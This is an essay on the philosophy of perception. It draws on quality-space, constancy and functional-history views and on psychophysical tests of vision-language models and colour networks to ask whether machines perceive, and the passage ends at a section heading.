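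We can't infer what the dimensions of a quality space are from how many there are. The human visual system compares red with green and yellow with blue, and Clark says that nobody would have guessed this from the fact that colours vary in three ways. The number of dimensions also depends on which stimuli the researcher uses. Three are enough for coloured lights in a dark tube, but not for brown, which appears only against a brighter surround, or for gloss and shadow.

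### Swapping red and green

A mirror image preserves every distance, so the distances do not determine which way round to draw the map. If we reverse the line, so that A is at 7, B at 4 and C at 0, the distances are still 3, 4 and 7. If we flip the triangle by moving A to (−3, 0), its sides are still 3, 4 and 5.

In the best-known objection to the quality-space view, ripe tomatoes cause in Sally the sensation that grass causes in Otto, and grass causes in her the sensation that tomatoes cause in him. She calls tomatoes red because everyone around her does, and she can tell apart exactly the same color patches as he can. If such a case is possible, two people can match in all their discriminations and still have different sensations.

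Defenders reply that such a swap would go unnoticed only if the space were symmetrical. Suppose a person has just three mental qualities, at positions 0, 3 and 7 on the line. In Otto, A causes the quality at 0, B the one at 3 and C the one at 7. In Sally, A and C are swapped, so A causes the quality at 7 and C the one at 0. A and B are then 4 steps apart for her but 3 steps apart for him, and a test would reveal the difference. If the qualities were at 0, 3 and 6 instead, the swap would leave all the distances the same, so the test would not reveal it.

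Clark argues that human colour space is lopsided, as one would expect of something that evolved. The most vivid yellow looks more like white than the most vivid red does. People can tell wavelengths apart more easily in some parts of the spectrum than in others. At dawn, reds and greens become visible before yellows and blues. He concludes from these asymmetries that any systematic inversion in humans would be detectable.

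That is a good reply about humans, but it doesn't show that inversion is impossible. Clark agrees that we can conceive of tomatoes causing the sensation that grass now causes, but he cannot conceive of orange remaining orange while coming to resemble blue more than yellow. An objector can still imagine a creature whose colour space is perfectly symmetrical. Rosenthal answers that the two halves of such a space would represent the same qualities, so the space would in effect fold over on itself. This is hard to reconcile with his own view that stimuli a perceiver can tell apart cause different qualities, since stimuli in opposite halves could be many steps apart.

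The problem is more serious for simple machines. If the tomato sorter only separates red from green, its space has two points, and swapping them leaves the space unchanged. A device that separates high notes from low ones has a space of the same shape. To identify the sorter's states as being about colour, we have to consider what causes them. Unlike Clark, Rosenthal does consider these causes.

### Mental qualities without consciousness

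Rosenthal's procedure does not require people to be aware of what they are discriminating. A forced guess counts as a response to a difference, and so does priming, in which one stimulus affects the response to the next. He therefore thinks that mental qualities can occur without consciousness.

Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, supports this with an experiment by Diana Raffman. She showed participants pairs of adjacent colour patches, some of which differed by less than they could consciously notice. Whenever a participant judged a pair to be the same, a disc appeared, and the participant adjusted its colour to match the pair. The settings roughly followed the wavelengths of the patches, even among pairs the participants had judged to be the same, so their visual systems had registered differences they were unaware of.

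Rosenthal also relies on an experiment by Norman, Akins and Kentridge in which people responded faster to a patch when an unseen patch of the same surface colour came before it. He argues that, because the effect required the colours to match, the unconscious state caused by the first patch must have had the same kind of quality as the conscious state caused by the second.

A critic could say that these effects come from non-mental brain processing. Rosenthal replies that if such processing could explain unconscious discrimination, it could explain conscious discrimination too. Conscious qualities would then play no part in telling things apart, which he finds hard to accept.

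This reply assumes that conscious and unconscious discrimination work in the same way. The unseen patch made responses only slightly faster. Sorting a basket of fruit by colour is more demanding, and conscious qualities might contribute to it even if non-mental processing explains the faster responses.

Rosenthal does not use discrimination tests to establish consciousness. In people, he treats sincere verbal report as the best indicator of it.

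### Seeing a dog as a dog

Berger and Rosenthal (2025), in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts*, argue that mental qualities alone are enough to perceive simple properties such as colour, shape and size. On their view, to see something as a dog, a perceiver also needs the concept of a dog, the same concept she uses to think about dogs. The dog's colour and shape cause mental qualities in her, which dispose her to apply the concept. Berger and Rosenthal call this step quasi-inferential. Like an inference, it leads fairly reliably from one state to another, but it starts from a quality rather than a thought.

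They use a dog mannequin to explain why mental qualities are not enough. Someone who sees it as a dog can conclude that there is a mammal in the room, but someone who sees only dog-like shapes and colours cannot. Their account also explains why a pile of laundry in a dark corner can still look like a horse to someone who knows it is laundry. Mental qualities depend heavily on the senses, so beliefs rarely change them, and the same qualities keep prompting the concept of a horse.

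Other philosophers reply that only the colours and shapes belong to perception, and that the concept "dog" belongs to a thought that follows. Berger and Rosenthal answer that the concept is more closely tied to the qualities than a later belief would be. This dispute is partly about how widely to use the word "perceive".

On their account, the tomato sorter could at most perceive redness, because it has no concept of ripeness. A vision-language model is a harder case. If it outputs "dog" for a photograph and then answers that the animal is a mammal, it has done something like applying a concept. But it could have learned from text alone that dogs are mammals. Only the answer "dog" has to depend on the photograph, and a researcher would have to change the photograph to check that it does.

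### From behaviour to internal states

The vision scientist Davida Teller used the term "linking propositions" for the assumptions that connect what people perceive with the states of their nervous systems. One is that identical states of the nervous system go with identical perceptions, so if two perceptions differ, the underlying states must differ too.

Similarly, if a machine reliably responds differently to two stimuli, some state in it must differ between them. Otherwise nothing could carry the difference from the sensor to the response. The responses must differ reliably because a system that guesses will sometimes give different answers by luck.

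Failing to tell two stimuli apart does not show that they put a system in the same state, because a later stage may lose the difference or the task may not use it. Raffman's participants judged two patches to be the same and then matched them differently. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) describes a similar gap in two language models. Their internal activity arranged temporal and spatial magnitudes in an orderly way, but the models did no better than chance at comparing them.

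Two stimuli are indistinguishable to all later stages only when they produce the same activity at a stage through which all the information passes, as exact model metamers would.

*Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) defines a just noticeable difference for models that process images and text as the threshold below which a change to the input doesn't affect the model's response. Smaller changes may still alter the activity inside the model, so the threshold is a limit on what we can learn from the model's responses.

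### Sensitivity and willingness to say yes

Many tests of vision-language models use yes-or-no questions. A model's score depends both on how well it can tell the cases apart and on how readily it says yes. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that the theory treats an observer as collecting evidence and saying yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

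Suppose the question is whether two photographs show the same animal. The hit rate, H, is how often the model says yes when they do. The false alarm rate, F, is how often it says yes when they don't. The sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the evidence varies normally from trial to trial, d′ is the distance between the means for matching and non-matching pairs. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those means. A negative c means the model is biased towards answering yes.

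Take two models with these results:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.84 | 0.933 |
| False alarm rate | 0.16 | 0.309 |
| d′ | about 2 | about 2 |
| c | 0 | −0.5 |
| Accuracy if half the pairs match | 84% | 81% |
| Accuracy if 90% of the pairs match | 84% | 91% |

d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 for model 1 and 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 for model 2. The models are equally good at telling the pairs apart, but model 2 outputs "yes" on weaker evidence, so it gets more of the matching pairs right and more of the others wrong. Which model looks better depends on how many matching pairs the test contains.

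*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) makes the same point about a vision-language model that judges whether damaged buildings are unsafe. If most of the buildings in a test are unsafe, a model that calls more buildings unsafe can score higher even if it is no better, or is worse, at telling unsafe buildings from safe ones.

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses d′ for the photograph question. If half the pairs match, a model that always says yes scores 50 per cent whatever the images show. Its d′ should be zero, but it can't be calculated because z is infinite for a rate of exactly 1. The paper therefore adds a half to the number of yeses and one to the number of trials, so 20 yeses out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21, or 0.976.

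The wording of a question can also change the criterion, so a model's "yes" depends partly on how the question was asked. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that attempts to bias language models' judgements mainly shifted the criterion and left sensitivity roughly unchanged, and concluded that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together.

### Measuring thresholds in vision-language models

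Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested eight open models much as vision scientists test people. They showed the models patches of grey noise in which light and dark alternated at a chosen rate, the spatial frequency. The contrast ran in 160 steps from 0, a uniform grey, to 0.8. They asked the models whether each image contained a pattern, wording the question in 25 ways, and used 10 images for every combination of contrast, frequency and wording.

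They then fitted a curve to the proportion of yes answers at each contrast. Such a curve, which relates responses to the strength of a stimulus, is a psychometric function. Theirs had the form

P(x) = 1 − e^(−(x/α)^β)

where x is the contrast, P(x) is the proportion of yes answers, α stretches the curve along the contrast axis and β sets its steepness. They defined the threshold as the contrast at which P(x) is 0.5, and the sensitivity as 1 divided by the threshold. With α = 0.1 and β = 2, for example, the threshold is about 0.083 and the sensitivity about 12.

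People are most sensitive to medium frequencies, about 4 to 6 cycles of light and dark per degree of the visual field. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compared the models' sensitivities across frequencies with people's. The correlation ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5VL-7B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5VL-3B. LLaVA-1.5-7B came closest to the human level of sensitivity, but its correlation was only 0.54. No model matched people in both its level of sensitivity and how that sensitivity varied with frequency. The models were mostly less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones.

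Rewording the question changed the estimates even though the images stayed the same, especially for the InternVL2.5 models. In terms of signal detection theory, a new wording may change a model's readiness to say yes without changing what it can detect. The fitted curve always starts at zero and has no term for false alarms, so fitting it assumes that a model never says yes to a uniform grey image. As a result, a model that readily says yes will appear to have a low threshold. The researchers could have separated the two effects by using the answers to the zero-contrast images they included.

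The comparison with people also depends on how pixels are converted to degrees of the visual field. For a person, an image covers fewer degrees the farther away it is, but a model has no viewing distance. The researchers chose to count 64 pixels as one degree, and a different choice would have shifted the models' curves relative to the human one.

A detection threshold gives only an edge of a quality space. Filling in the space requires just noticeable differences between stimuli that the system can detect. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) describes such a measurement. The researchers trained an image model on pairs of charts showing data with different correlations and tested it on new pairs. They ran 100 simulated participants, with 400 pairs for each starting level of correlation, and defined the just noticeable difference as the difference in correlation at which the model was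 right 75 per cent of the time. The results were very close to the average human thresholds. Because the model had to compare two charts, a tendency to say yes could not inflate its score.

This does not show that the model senses correlation, because researchers can measure a smallest reliable difference for almost anything that varies by degrees. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, one of the two language models compared numbers without using a sensor. Its comparisons depended on the ratio between the numbers, as people's quick estimates of quantity do, and its threshold was a difference of about 20 per cent, although that estimate was imprecise.

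### A space without a perceiver

Suppose a paint shop has a device that shines light on a sample and turns the reflected light into three numbers. Its makers have tuned it to tell apart exactly the samples that a customer with normal vision can. We could build a quality space for the device using Rosenthal's procedure, and it would be as lopsided as the customer's. We could then pick out the reading that corresponds to orange, but few people would conclude that the device sees orange.

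The conclusion depends on the fourth step of the procedure, in which Rosenthal moves from discriminations to mental qualities. This step is reasonable for the customer, because we already accept that she perceives colours and want to know which quality she has. But when the device tells samples apart, that shows only that some state in it differs from one sample to another. Rosenthal says that perceptual discrimination would be impossible without mental qualities. If this applies to every system that tells stimuli apart, the device has mental qualities, but the term means little more than an internal state that varies with the stimulus. If it applies only to perceivers, something other than the quality space has to show which systems are perceivers. Rosenthal also remarks that people making perceptual decisions work somewhat like measuring devices.

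Berger and Rosenthal hold that mental qualities are enough for perceiving simple properties, so they cannot say that the device fails to perceive because it has no concepts. They also think it is clear that fish and jumping spiders have mental qualities, whether or not these animals have concepts.

Researchers have recovered colour and pitch spaces from models trained only on text, which raises a similar difficulty. Clark defines a quality without mentioning stimuli, so a state's position in such a space might identify it as the counterpart of orange if it is a sensory state, but cannot show that it is one.

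## The constancy view: why telling stimuli apart may not be perceiving

The paint-shop device tells apart the same samples as the customer, but its task is easier because it shines its own light on every sample. The customer has to recognise the colour of a wall in the morning, at dusk and under a lamp, even though the light reaching her eyes keeps changing. This ability is called perceptual constancy, and Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) and *Perception: First Form of Mind* (2022) that it separates perceiving from sensing.

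Suppose a grey card lies in the sun and a white card lies in the shade. The light that a card sends to a camera depends on how much light falls on it and how much of that light it reflects:

L = E × R

L is the luminance, or the amount of light coming from the card. E is the illumination falling on it, and R is its reflectance, the proportion of light it sends back. Say the sun provides 400 units of light and the shade 100, and that the grey card reflects 20 per cent and the white card 80 per cent. The luminances are then:

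| | In sun (E = 400) | In shade (E = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Grey card (R = 0.2) | 80 | 20 |
| White card (R = 0.8) | 320 | 80 |

The grey card in the sun and the white card in the shade both send 80 units of light, so the light from a card alone doesn't show which card it is. *An Evolutionary Hypothesis for White's Illusion* (2026) describes this as a central difficulty in explaining how people see lightness, which is how light or dark a surface appears. A system that tracks light intensity confuses these two cards, and it responds differently to the white card when someone moves it from sun to shade. A system that tracks surface lightness responds to a given card the same way in either place.

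### Registration and representation

Burge calls what the intensity tracker does registration. *Reply to Block* (Burge, 2014) defines a registering state as one that is caused by some feature of the environment and has the function of correlating with it, but has no accuracy conditions. Accuracy conditions are the circumstances in which a state would be correct, and a perceptual state has them by nature. If a system represents the card as white, its state is accurate if the card is white and inaccurate if it is grey.

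We could describe almost anything as accurate or inaccurate. In *Origins of Perception* (2010), a lecture that Barcellos (2026) translated into Portuguese, Burge points out that one could treat a planet's orbital state as a more or less accurate representation of its usual path around the sun, but that this would add nothing to astronomy. He thinks that talk of representation also adds nothing to our understanding of a plant's sensitivity to light, a paramecium's sensitivity to chemicals or a water pump's sensitivity to the water level, because causes, correlations and biological functions explain these responses completely.

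Burge argues that vision science is different because its main problem is the one the cards present. Different surroundings can stimulate the eye in exactly the same way. The science explains how the visual system still arrives at a state about one particular set of surroundings, and when that state is wrong. Because accuracy and error are part of this explanation, he concludes that perceptual representation is a real kind of state and not just a convenient way of describing a system, which is how McCarthy justified crediting a thermostat with beliefs.

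Constancy matters because it gives us reason to say that a state is about the card. The intensity tracker's state changes whenever the stimulation of its sensor changes, so we have no reason to say that it is about anything beyond that stimulation. The lightness tracker's state stays the same when the stimulation changes, as long as the card is the same. Burge calls this objectification, and he describes perception as "a sensory capacity for objectified representation" (quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Origins of Objectivity*). He holds that constancies are necessary and sufficient for perception.

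### Turning the cards into a test

We can find out which kind of system we have by varying the illumination and the card independently and seeing whether the response changes with one or the other. The most informative comparison is between the two cards that send 80 units. If a system has learned to pick out white cards and picks the white one in the shade but not the grey one in the sun, it cannot be relying on the intensity of the light from the card.

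The system could instead be comparing the card with its surroundings. Suppose the cards lie on tables that reflect 40 per cent of the light. A table sends 160 units in the sun and 40 in the shade. The grey card therefore always sends half as much light as the table, and the white card twice as much. A system that divides the card's luminance by the table's will get all four cases right. But if someone puts the grey card on a black cloth that reflects 10 per cent, the card sends twice as much light as the cloth, and the system will classify the card as white.

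A system could also pass by storing the four cases as a list, with entries such as "80 units against a background of 160: grey". This fails on new combinations. If cloud lets through 200 units, the grey card reflects 40 and the table 80, which matches no entry. Researchers therefore need to test combinations of light, surface and background that were not in the system's training. This is hard with a model trained on a vast number of photographs, because a combination that seems new to the researcher may be close to many that the model has already processed.

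If the system passes with new combinations, its response follows the surface over the range tested, and something inside it must carry information about the surface. But in a vision-language model, the answer may still come from something more like thought. The model might register 80 units of light, recognise that the card is in the shade, and work out that it must be white, as a photographer with a light meter could without looking at the card.

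### Networks that recover surface colour

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020) ran a version of this test with colour in place of lightness in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*. They generated images of objects floating in a room, using 2,115 shapes, 1,600 surface colours and 279 natural illuminations, and trained networks to name the colour of each object's surface. They then tested the networks under four new lights, two of which were reddish or greenish in a way that no training light was.

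The networks trained under varied light did very well even with lights they had never encountered, so they had not just memorised a list of lights. Like people, they did better with new lights that resembled daylight. Their accuracy fell sharply as the researchers removed cues, for example by taking coloured patches off the back wall or lighting the background differently from the object.

*Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) compared a network with people, using a task very close to the one with the cards. Twenty participants in virtual reality memorised a grey lizard under neutral light. The light then changed, say to blue, and after a minute they had to find the same lizard among five. One lizard had the original grey surface, so it now sent bluish light to the eye. Another had a yellowish surface that,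 under the blue light, sent the same light to the eye as the grey lizard had under neutral light. Two others had surface colours between these two, and the fifth had a colour beyond the grey one, on the side away from the yellowish one.

The researchers scored the choices with a constancy index:

CCI = 100 × |T − M| / |T − R|

R is the colour of the lizard with the same surface as the original, T is the colour of the lizard that sends the same light as the original, and M is the match inferred from the person's choices. Scores run from 0, for someone who always matched the light, to 100, for someone who always matched the surface. A match three quarters of the way from T to R would score 75.

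The network had learned from rendered images to predict the surface colour at each point. The researchers retrained part of it on the two scenes in the experiment, an office and a landscape, and calculated its match from its predictions for the five lizards. Both the people and the network had high constancy in the ordinary scenes. The researchers then altered the scenes so that particular cues no longer helped. The scores changed by the following number of points:

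| Change to the scene | People, indoors | Network, indoors | People, outdoors | Network, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the light from the surface under the lizard constant | −23.8 | −17.0 | −14.4 | −16.1 |
| Added a bright object that always looked neutral | −8.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −11.2 |
| Added objects with colours opposed to the light | −23.3 | −37.1 | −13.6 | −64.0 |
| Recoloured the surroundings to oppose the light | −75.7 | −87.1 | −72.9 | −78.4 |

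Recolouring the surroundings had by far the largest effect on both. Like moving the grey card onto the black cloth, it makes the surroundings a misleading guide to the light. The network's large drop when objects were added is less reliable. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues warn that the index can swing widely when the network's estimates for the five lizards are close together.

On a scale where 1 means agreeing with people as well as people agree with one another, the network scored 0.76. The best of the older colour-correction algorithms scored about 0.57, and one that assumes the brightest patch is white scored 0.02. The network had already trained on the five lights in these scenes, so only the altered scenes tested it on new combinations. The similar drops in those scenes suggest that the network relies on some of the same cues as people, which is evidence about how it achieves constancy,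 but two systems can share a cue even if only one of them perceives.

### Constancy in vision-language models

These networks learned specifically to recover surface colours. Vision-language models have much broader training, and researchers can ask them about constancy in words. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave 155 models questions about photographs, videos and pictures from classic psychology experiments. The models averaged 72 per cent on shape constancy, 59 per cent on colour and 58 per cent on size. Accuracy ranged from below 20 per cent to above 90, and models with ten times as many parameters tended to score about 12 points higher.

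A model could answer some of these questions from general knowledge. A dinner plate seen at an angle projects an ellipse, but anyone who knows plates are round can say it is round. Sun and colleagues themselves ask whether the models have "functional" constancy, a real insensitivity to physical changes such as lighting, or only "correlational" constancy, a by-product of the cases their training data cover.

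In *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) used objects for which general knowledge is little help. They rendered spheres, bumpy balls and blobs, ten shapes in all, under six kinds of lighting and in 135 materials that varied in how shiny and metallic they were. In the simplest task, the viewer saw a reference object and chose which of two others had the same material. These two candidates matched each other in shape and lighting but differed from the reference in one or the other. The researchers tested 12 models and collected seven human answers for every trial.

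People chose correctly 80 per cent of the time and the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, 77 per cent, where guessing would give 50. An older model, LLaVA-1.6, was at chance. Qwen did about as well as people when the lighting changed (79.9 per cent against 77.3), but worse when the shape changed (74.1 per cent against 83.1). Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues suggest that the artificial shapes may partly explain that gap.

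This is good evidence that the model does more than match raw brightness. It is less decisive than the lizard experiment because the researchers chose the incorrect candidates for their general difficulty, not so that one would send the same light as the reference. Such a candidate would directly test whether the model matches the light or the surface.

Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues also report that models improved on their hardest trials when the researchers added other objects as context. They selected each model's worst fifth of trials and compared its scores on them with and without the context. Some improvement is likely on any such retest, because a model that guesses will have had bad luck on its worst trials. Across all trials, Qwen did slightly worse with the context, at 74.5 per cent, and people dropped to 77.3 per cent.

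In another task, Qwen and people judged whether two objects had the same material, and Qwen more readily called them the same. When the materials differed and Qwen reported differences in both shininess and metallic look, it still called the material the same 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for people. This is the same kind of bias as a readiness to say yes, and it would look like constancy in a test that used only unchanged surfaces.

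A model's failure to understand how light falls on a scene is weak evidence that it lacks constancy. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues note that people can have good colour constancy and still be poor at estimating the colour of the light. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) found that vision-language models could tell which way a visible shadow pointed, but all except Gemini-3.1-pro were at chance in judging whether a shadow was physically consistent with its scene. Gemini-3.1-pro did better than chance but remained far below people.

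The checker-shadow illusion would be a good test of whether these models have human-like lightness constancy. Two squares on a chessboard are the same shade of grey on the page, but one seems to lie in a shadow and looks lighter. A model with this constancy should judge the squares to be different, although comparing their pixels would show that they match. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) showed the figure to several models but told them to pick a square at random. Gemini-3.1-flash picked the same one in all 50 trials, which is evidence of a habit in choosing but not of how light either square appeared to the model. Researchers would also need to redraw the figure for a proper test, since a model may have learned from text that the two squares match.

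### Block's signs of perception

Constancy is meant to separate perception from registration. The philosopher Ned Block, in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), is concerned with the other border, between perception and thought. This matters for vision-language models because they might work out that the card is white. Nes and colleagues, working from Block's manuscript, list several of his markers:

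- **Adaptation:** after looking at an angry face for a while, people tend to see an ambiguous face as fearful.
- **Binocular rivalry:** when each eye receives a different picture, people usually see first one and then the other.
- **Pop-out:** a red dot among green ones stands out at once, however many green ones there are.

Block also argues that perception lacks some of the logical structure of thought. A Necker cube is a line drawing in which either of two square faces can look nearer. We can think "one or the other is nearer", but our perception switches between the two and never represents "one or the other".

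Researchers could look for pop-out in an artificial system by adding more green dots and checking whether accuracy drops. Response time, the measure used with humans, would not work for a network that processes the whole image in one pass, because such a network takes the same number of steps however many dots there are. Accuracy might also fall for an unrelated reason, such as the dots becoming too small for the encoder to resolve.

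Adaptation requires something to carry over from one stimulus to the next. If a vision encoder processes each image separately with fixed weights, earlier faces cannot affect how it encodes the next one. The language model could still be affected, since the earlier images remain in its input. But if it called an ambiguous face fearful after twenty angry ones, this might only be a contrast in judgement, as when people call a mild winter day warm after a week of frost. In people, the time course helps to distinguish perceptual adaptation from a contrast in judgement. Burge reports that adaptation in the first visual area of the cortex requires at least half a second of exposure, while later stages can adapt after about 150 milliseconds. A single pass through a network has no comparable exposure time.

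Rivalry is the most closely tied to biological hardware. We could show conflicting pictures to a robot's two cameras, but its network could alternate between them only if it had activity that persists and competes over time. A vision-language model asked about a Necker cube fifty times might give both answers, but random selection among likely words would also produce that result.

If a machine lacks these signs, that is weak evidence that it does not perceive, because the signs may depend on how brains process signals. Having them would be stronger evidence that it does, though Burge doubts that adaptation can settle even the human cases. Seeing a face always depends on seeing shapes, so adaptation to the shapes alone might change which expression we attribute to the face. In one set of experiments, about 45 per cent of the after-effect of looking at upright faces was not specific to faces.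 Burge also holds that adaptation occurs in mere registration, so a system that adapted might be sensing without perceiving.

For the cards, a more direct approach is to look inside the model. If a simple classifier can recover the card's reflectance from the vision encoder's output, under new lights and on new backgrounds, the information is available before the language model can do any reasoning. If the reflectance can be recovered only from later layers, the answer may depend on an inference.

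### Is constancy the right standard?

Many small creatures find food and escape danger by responding to a signal. A worm that crawls away from light does well enough without representing any surface, and it can seem arbitrary to deny that it perceives the light. Dilworth, who counts earthworms as low-level perceivers, would agree. Burge replies that his standard is not an intellectual one, since he thinks perception occurs in "very simple animal psychologies", without concepts or propositional thought. In Wolfgang Schwarz's summary of Burge's view, a perceiver needs no language and need not know what makes something the kind of object it is. Burge excludes animals whose behaviour we can explain fully by registration. So the disagreement is partly about whether "perceive" should follow ordinary usage or mark a distinction that helps to explain behaviour.

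A harder problem is that constancy comes in degrees, and people's constancy is far from complete. When Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues changed the lighting on objects with the same shininess and metallic properties, people reported a difference in glossiness 63 per cent of the time. The participants in virtual reality still perceived the lizards when recoloured surroundings cut their scores by over 70 points. Burge can answer that perception requires a capacity for constancy, and that this capacity may fail in unusual conditions. On his view, such a failure is a misperception, which is possible only for something capable of perceiving.

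It is still unclear how much capacity is enough. Suppose an engineer fixes a white tile beside the conveyor belt and programs the tomato sorter to divide the red light from each tomato by the red light from the tile. A red lamp increases both, so it no longer causes the sorter to classify an unripe tomato as ripe. If constancy is sufficient for perception, adding this one division seems to turn a sensor into a perceiver. Automatic white balance in an ordinary camera makes a similar correction for a whole picture.

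Burge has two ways to resist this. He defines a constancy as a capacity to represent a property under "a wide range" of stimulation, whereas the tile helps only when the same light falls on it and on the tomato. He also holds that perception always comes with short-term perceptual memory and anticipation, and that together they guide action. A camera that corrects the colours in a photograph has no such memory or anticipation. But a system could pass the card test without meeting these further requirements. To test for memory, a researcher might cover the white card, change the light, and see whether the system still treats it as the same card when it reappears.

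A defender of behavioural evidence can also object that constancy is itself a pattern of discrimination, since we find out whether a system has it by observing which differences it responds to. Burge accepts much of this. In *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), he says that a perceiver must be able to discriminate whatever it perceives, and that those discriminations must be part of a constancy. Behaviour is therefore still evidence on his view, but a list of the pairs that a system can tell apart is not enough, because the intensity tracker and the lightness tracker can both tell a white card from a grey one when the two lie side by side in the sun.

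It is not enough either for a system to treat the white card alike in sun and shade, since a broken sensor would do that too. People can see both that the card is more brightly lit in the sun and that it is the same white as in the shade. A system that could sort the four cards by surface or by illumination, depending on which it was asked about, would match people much more closely than one that could sort them in only one of these ways.

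## The functional-history view: whether training can make a state perceptual

A system that divides a card's brightness by that of its background will classify a grey card on black cloth as white. This looks like a mistake, but because the system does it every time, one could also say that its state stands for "twice as bright as the background" and is correct. On the functional-history view, the right description depends on what the state is for, which depends on how the system came to have it.

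The philosophers Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the best-known versions of this view, called teleosemantics. They borrow the notion of function from biology. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains, the heart's function is to pump blood because animals evolved hearts that did so. Hearts also thump, but that is not why animals have them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give the general rule that a trait's function is the past effect that explains why it has persisted.

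For Dretske, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Smoke indicates fire, but indicating fire is not its function, so it does not represent fire. Millikan holds that a state represents what had to be the case for the organism's use of it to succeed. Neander holds that a state represents what the sensory system was selected to respond to by producing it.

These versions can differ on what a particular animal's state represents. A toad snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. On Millikan's account, the state that triggers the snap represents food, because snapping helped the toad's ancestors only when they swallowed something nourishing. On Neander's, it represents something small, dark and moving, since those are the features the toad's visual system responds to. If the toad snaps at a moving pellet, it has misperceived on the first account but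 not on the second. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that functions leave content indeterminate in this way.

Both accounts nevertheless provide a standard of error. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of neurons in the primary visual cortex whose function is to detect edges. If they fire when there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene. Errors can even be more common than successes. An animal may flee from harmless noises most of the time, because a false alarm does it much less harm than failing to notice a predator. Its alarm state still represents a predator, because the state persisted in the population by helping animals avoid predators.

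### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning kills him in a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, has every disposition Davidson had, but no ancestors and no past. When a branch falls towards him, light from it reaches his eyes and he gets ready to duck. He perceives the branch by Dilworth's definition, but on the functional-history view, neither evolution nor learning has given any of his states a function, so none of them represents a branch.

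Critics find this conclusion absurd, because Swampman would duck as well as anyone. Some defenders accept it and reply that they are explaining representation in actual animals, as a biologist explains actual hearts, and that intuitions about such an unlikely creature are weak evidence against their theory. Davidson thought his double could not recognise anyone, because it had never met anyone.

According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a more moderate answer. He accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled representational content, but denies that the relevant functions must come from evolution, so Swampman could acquire them by learning. This limits the problem to his first moments, though it is still odd that he would perceive the tenth branch but not the first when he ducks equally well from both. A defender can answer that we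 have no basis for calling his first response right or wrong. If he ducks from a harmless shadow, we call it a mistake because we are thinking of Davidson, whose ducking did have a purpose.

The same puzzle arises for a machine. Suppose someone fills a file with random numbers and happens to produce exactly the weights of the trained tomato sorter. The two machines would push the same tomatoes, but on the functional-history view only the trained one would have states with functions. An ordinary copy of the trained sorter would have them too, because it has its weights as a result of the original's training, much as a child has a heart because hearts helped its ancestors.

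Dilworth denied that machines have evolutionary functions, but his examples were shutters, gauges and thermostats, which people design part by part. A neural network, unlike these devices, has a history of training.

### How training keeps a detector

Suppose the tomato sorter has two detectors. The activity of the red detector, r, is 1 if the tomato sends back mostly red light and 0 if it doesn't. The activity of the stalk detector, s, is 1 if the stalk faces the camera and 0 otherwise. The network computes a score:

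y = wᵣr + wₛs

Here wᵣ and wₛ are the weights. The target, t, is 1 for a ripe tomato and 0 for an unripe one, and the error is e = t − y. After each tomato, the training algorithm changes each weight by

change = rate × error × activity of the detector

This is gradient descent on the squared error, which means that each weight moves in the direction that would reduce the squared error on that tomato. If the rate is 0.5 and both weights start at 0.2, four tomatoes have these effects:

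| Tomato | r | s | Target | Score | Error | New wᵣ | New wₛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe, stalk visible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unripe, stalk visible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ripe, stalk hidden | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Unripe, stalk visible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

The first tomato increases both weights, because both detectors were active when the score was too low. The stalk detector's weight then loses that increase, because the detector is also active for unripe tomatoes. With more tomatoes like these, wᵣ approaches 1 and wₛ approaches 0.

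In a network with more layers, training also changes the detectors. Suppose the red detector's output is r = ux, where x is the amount of red light and u is an earlier weight. The change in u is rate × error × wᵣ × x. The more the score depends on the red detector, the more each error changes how that detector responds to light. Once wₛ is close to 0, errors hardly change the stalk detector.

The finished sorter relies on its red detector because responding to red reduced errors during training. This is the same kind of explanation as the one for hearts.

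### Does training confer functions?

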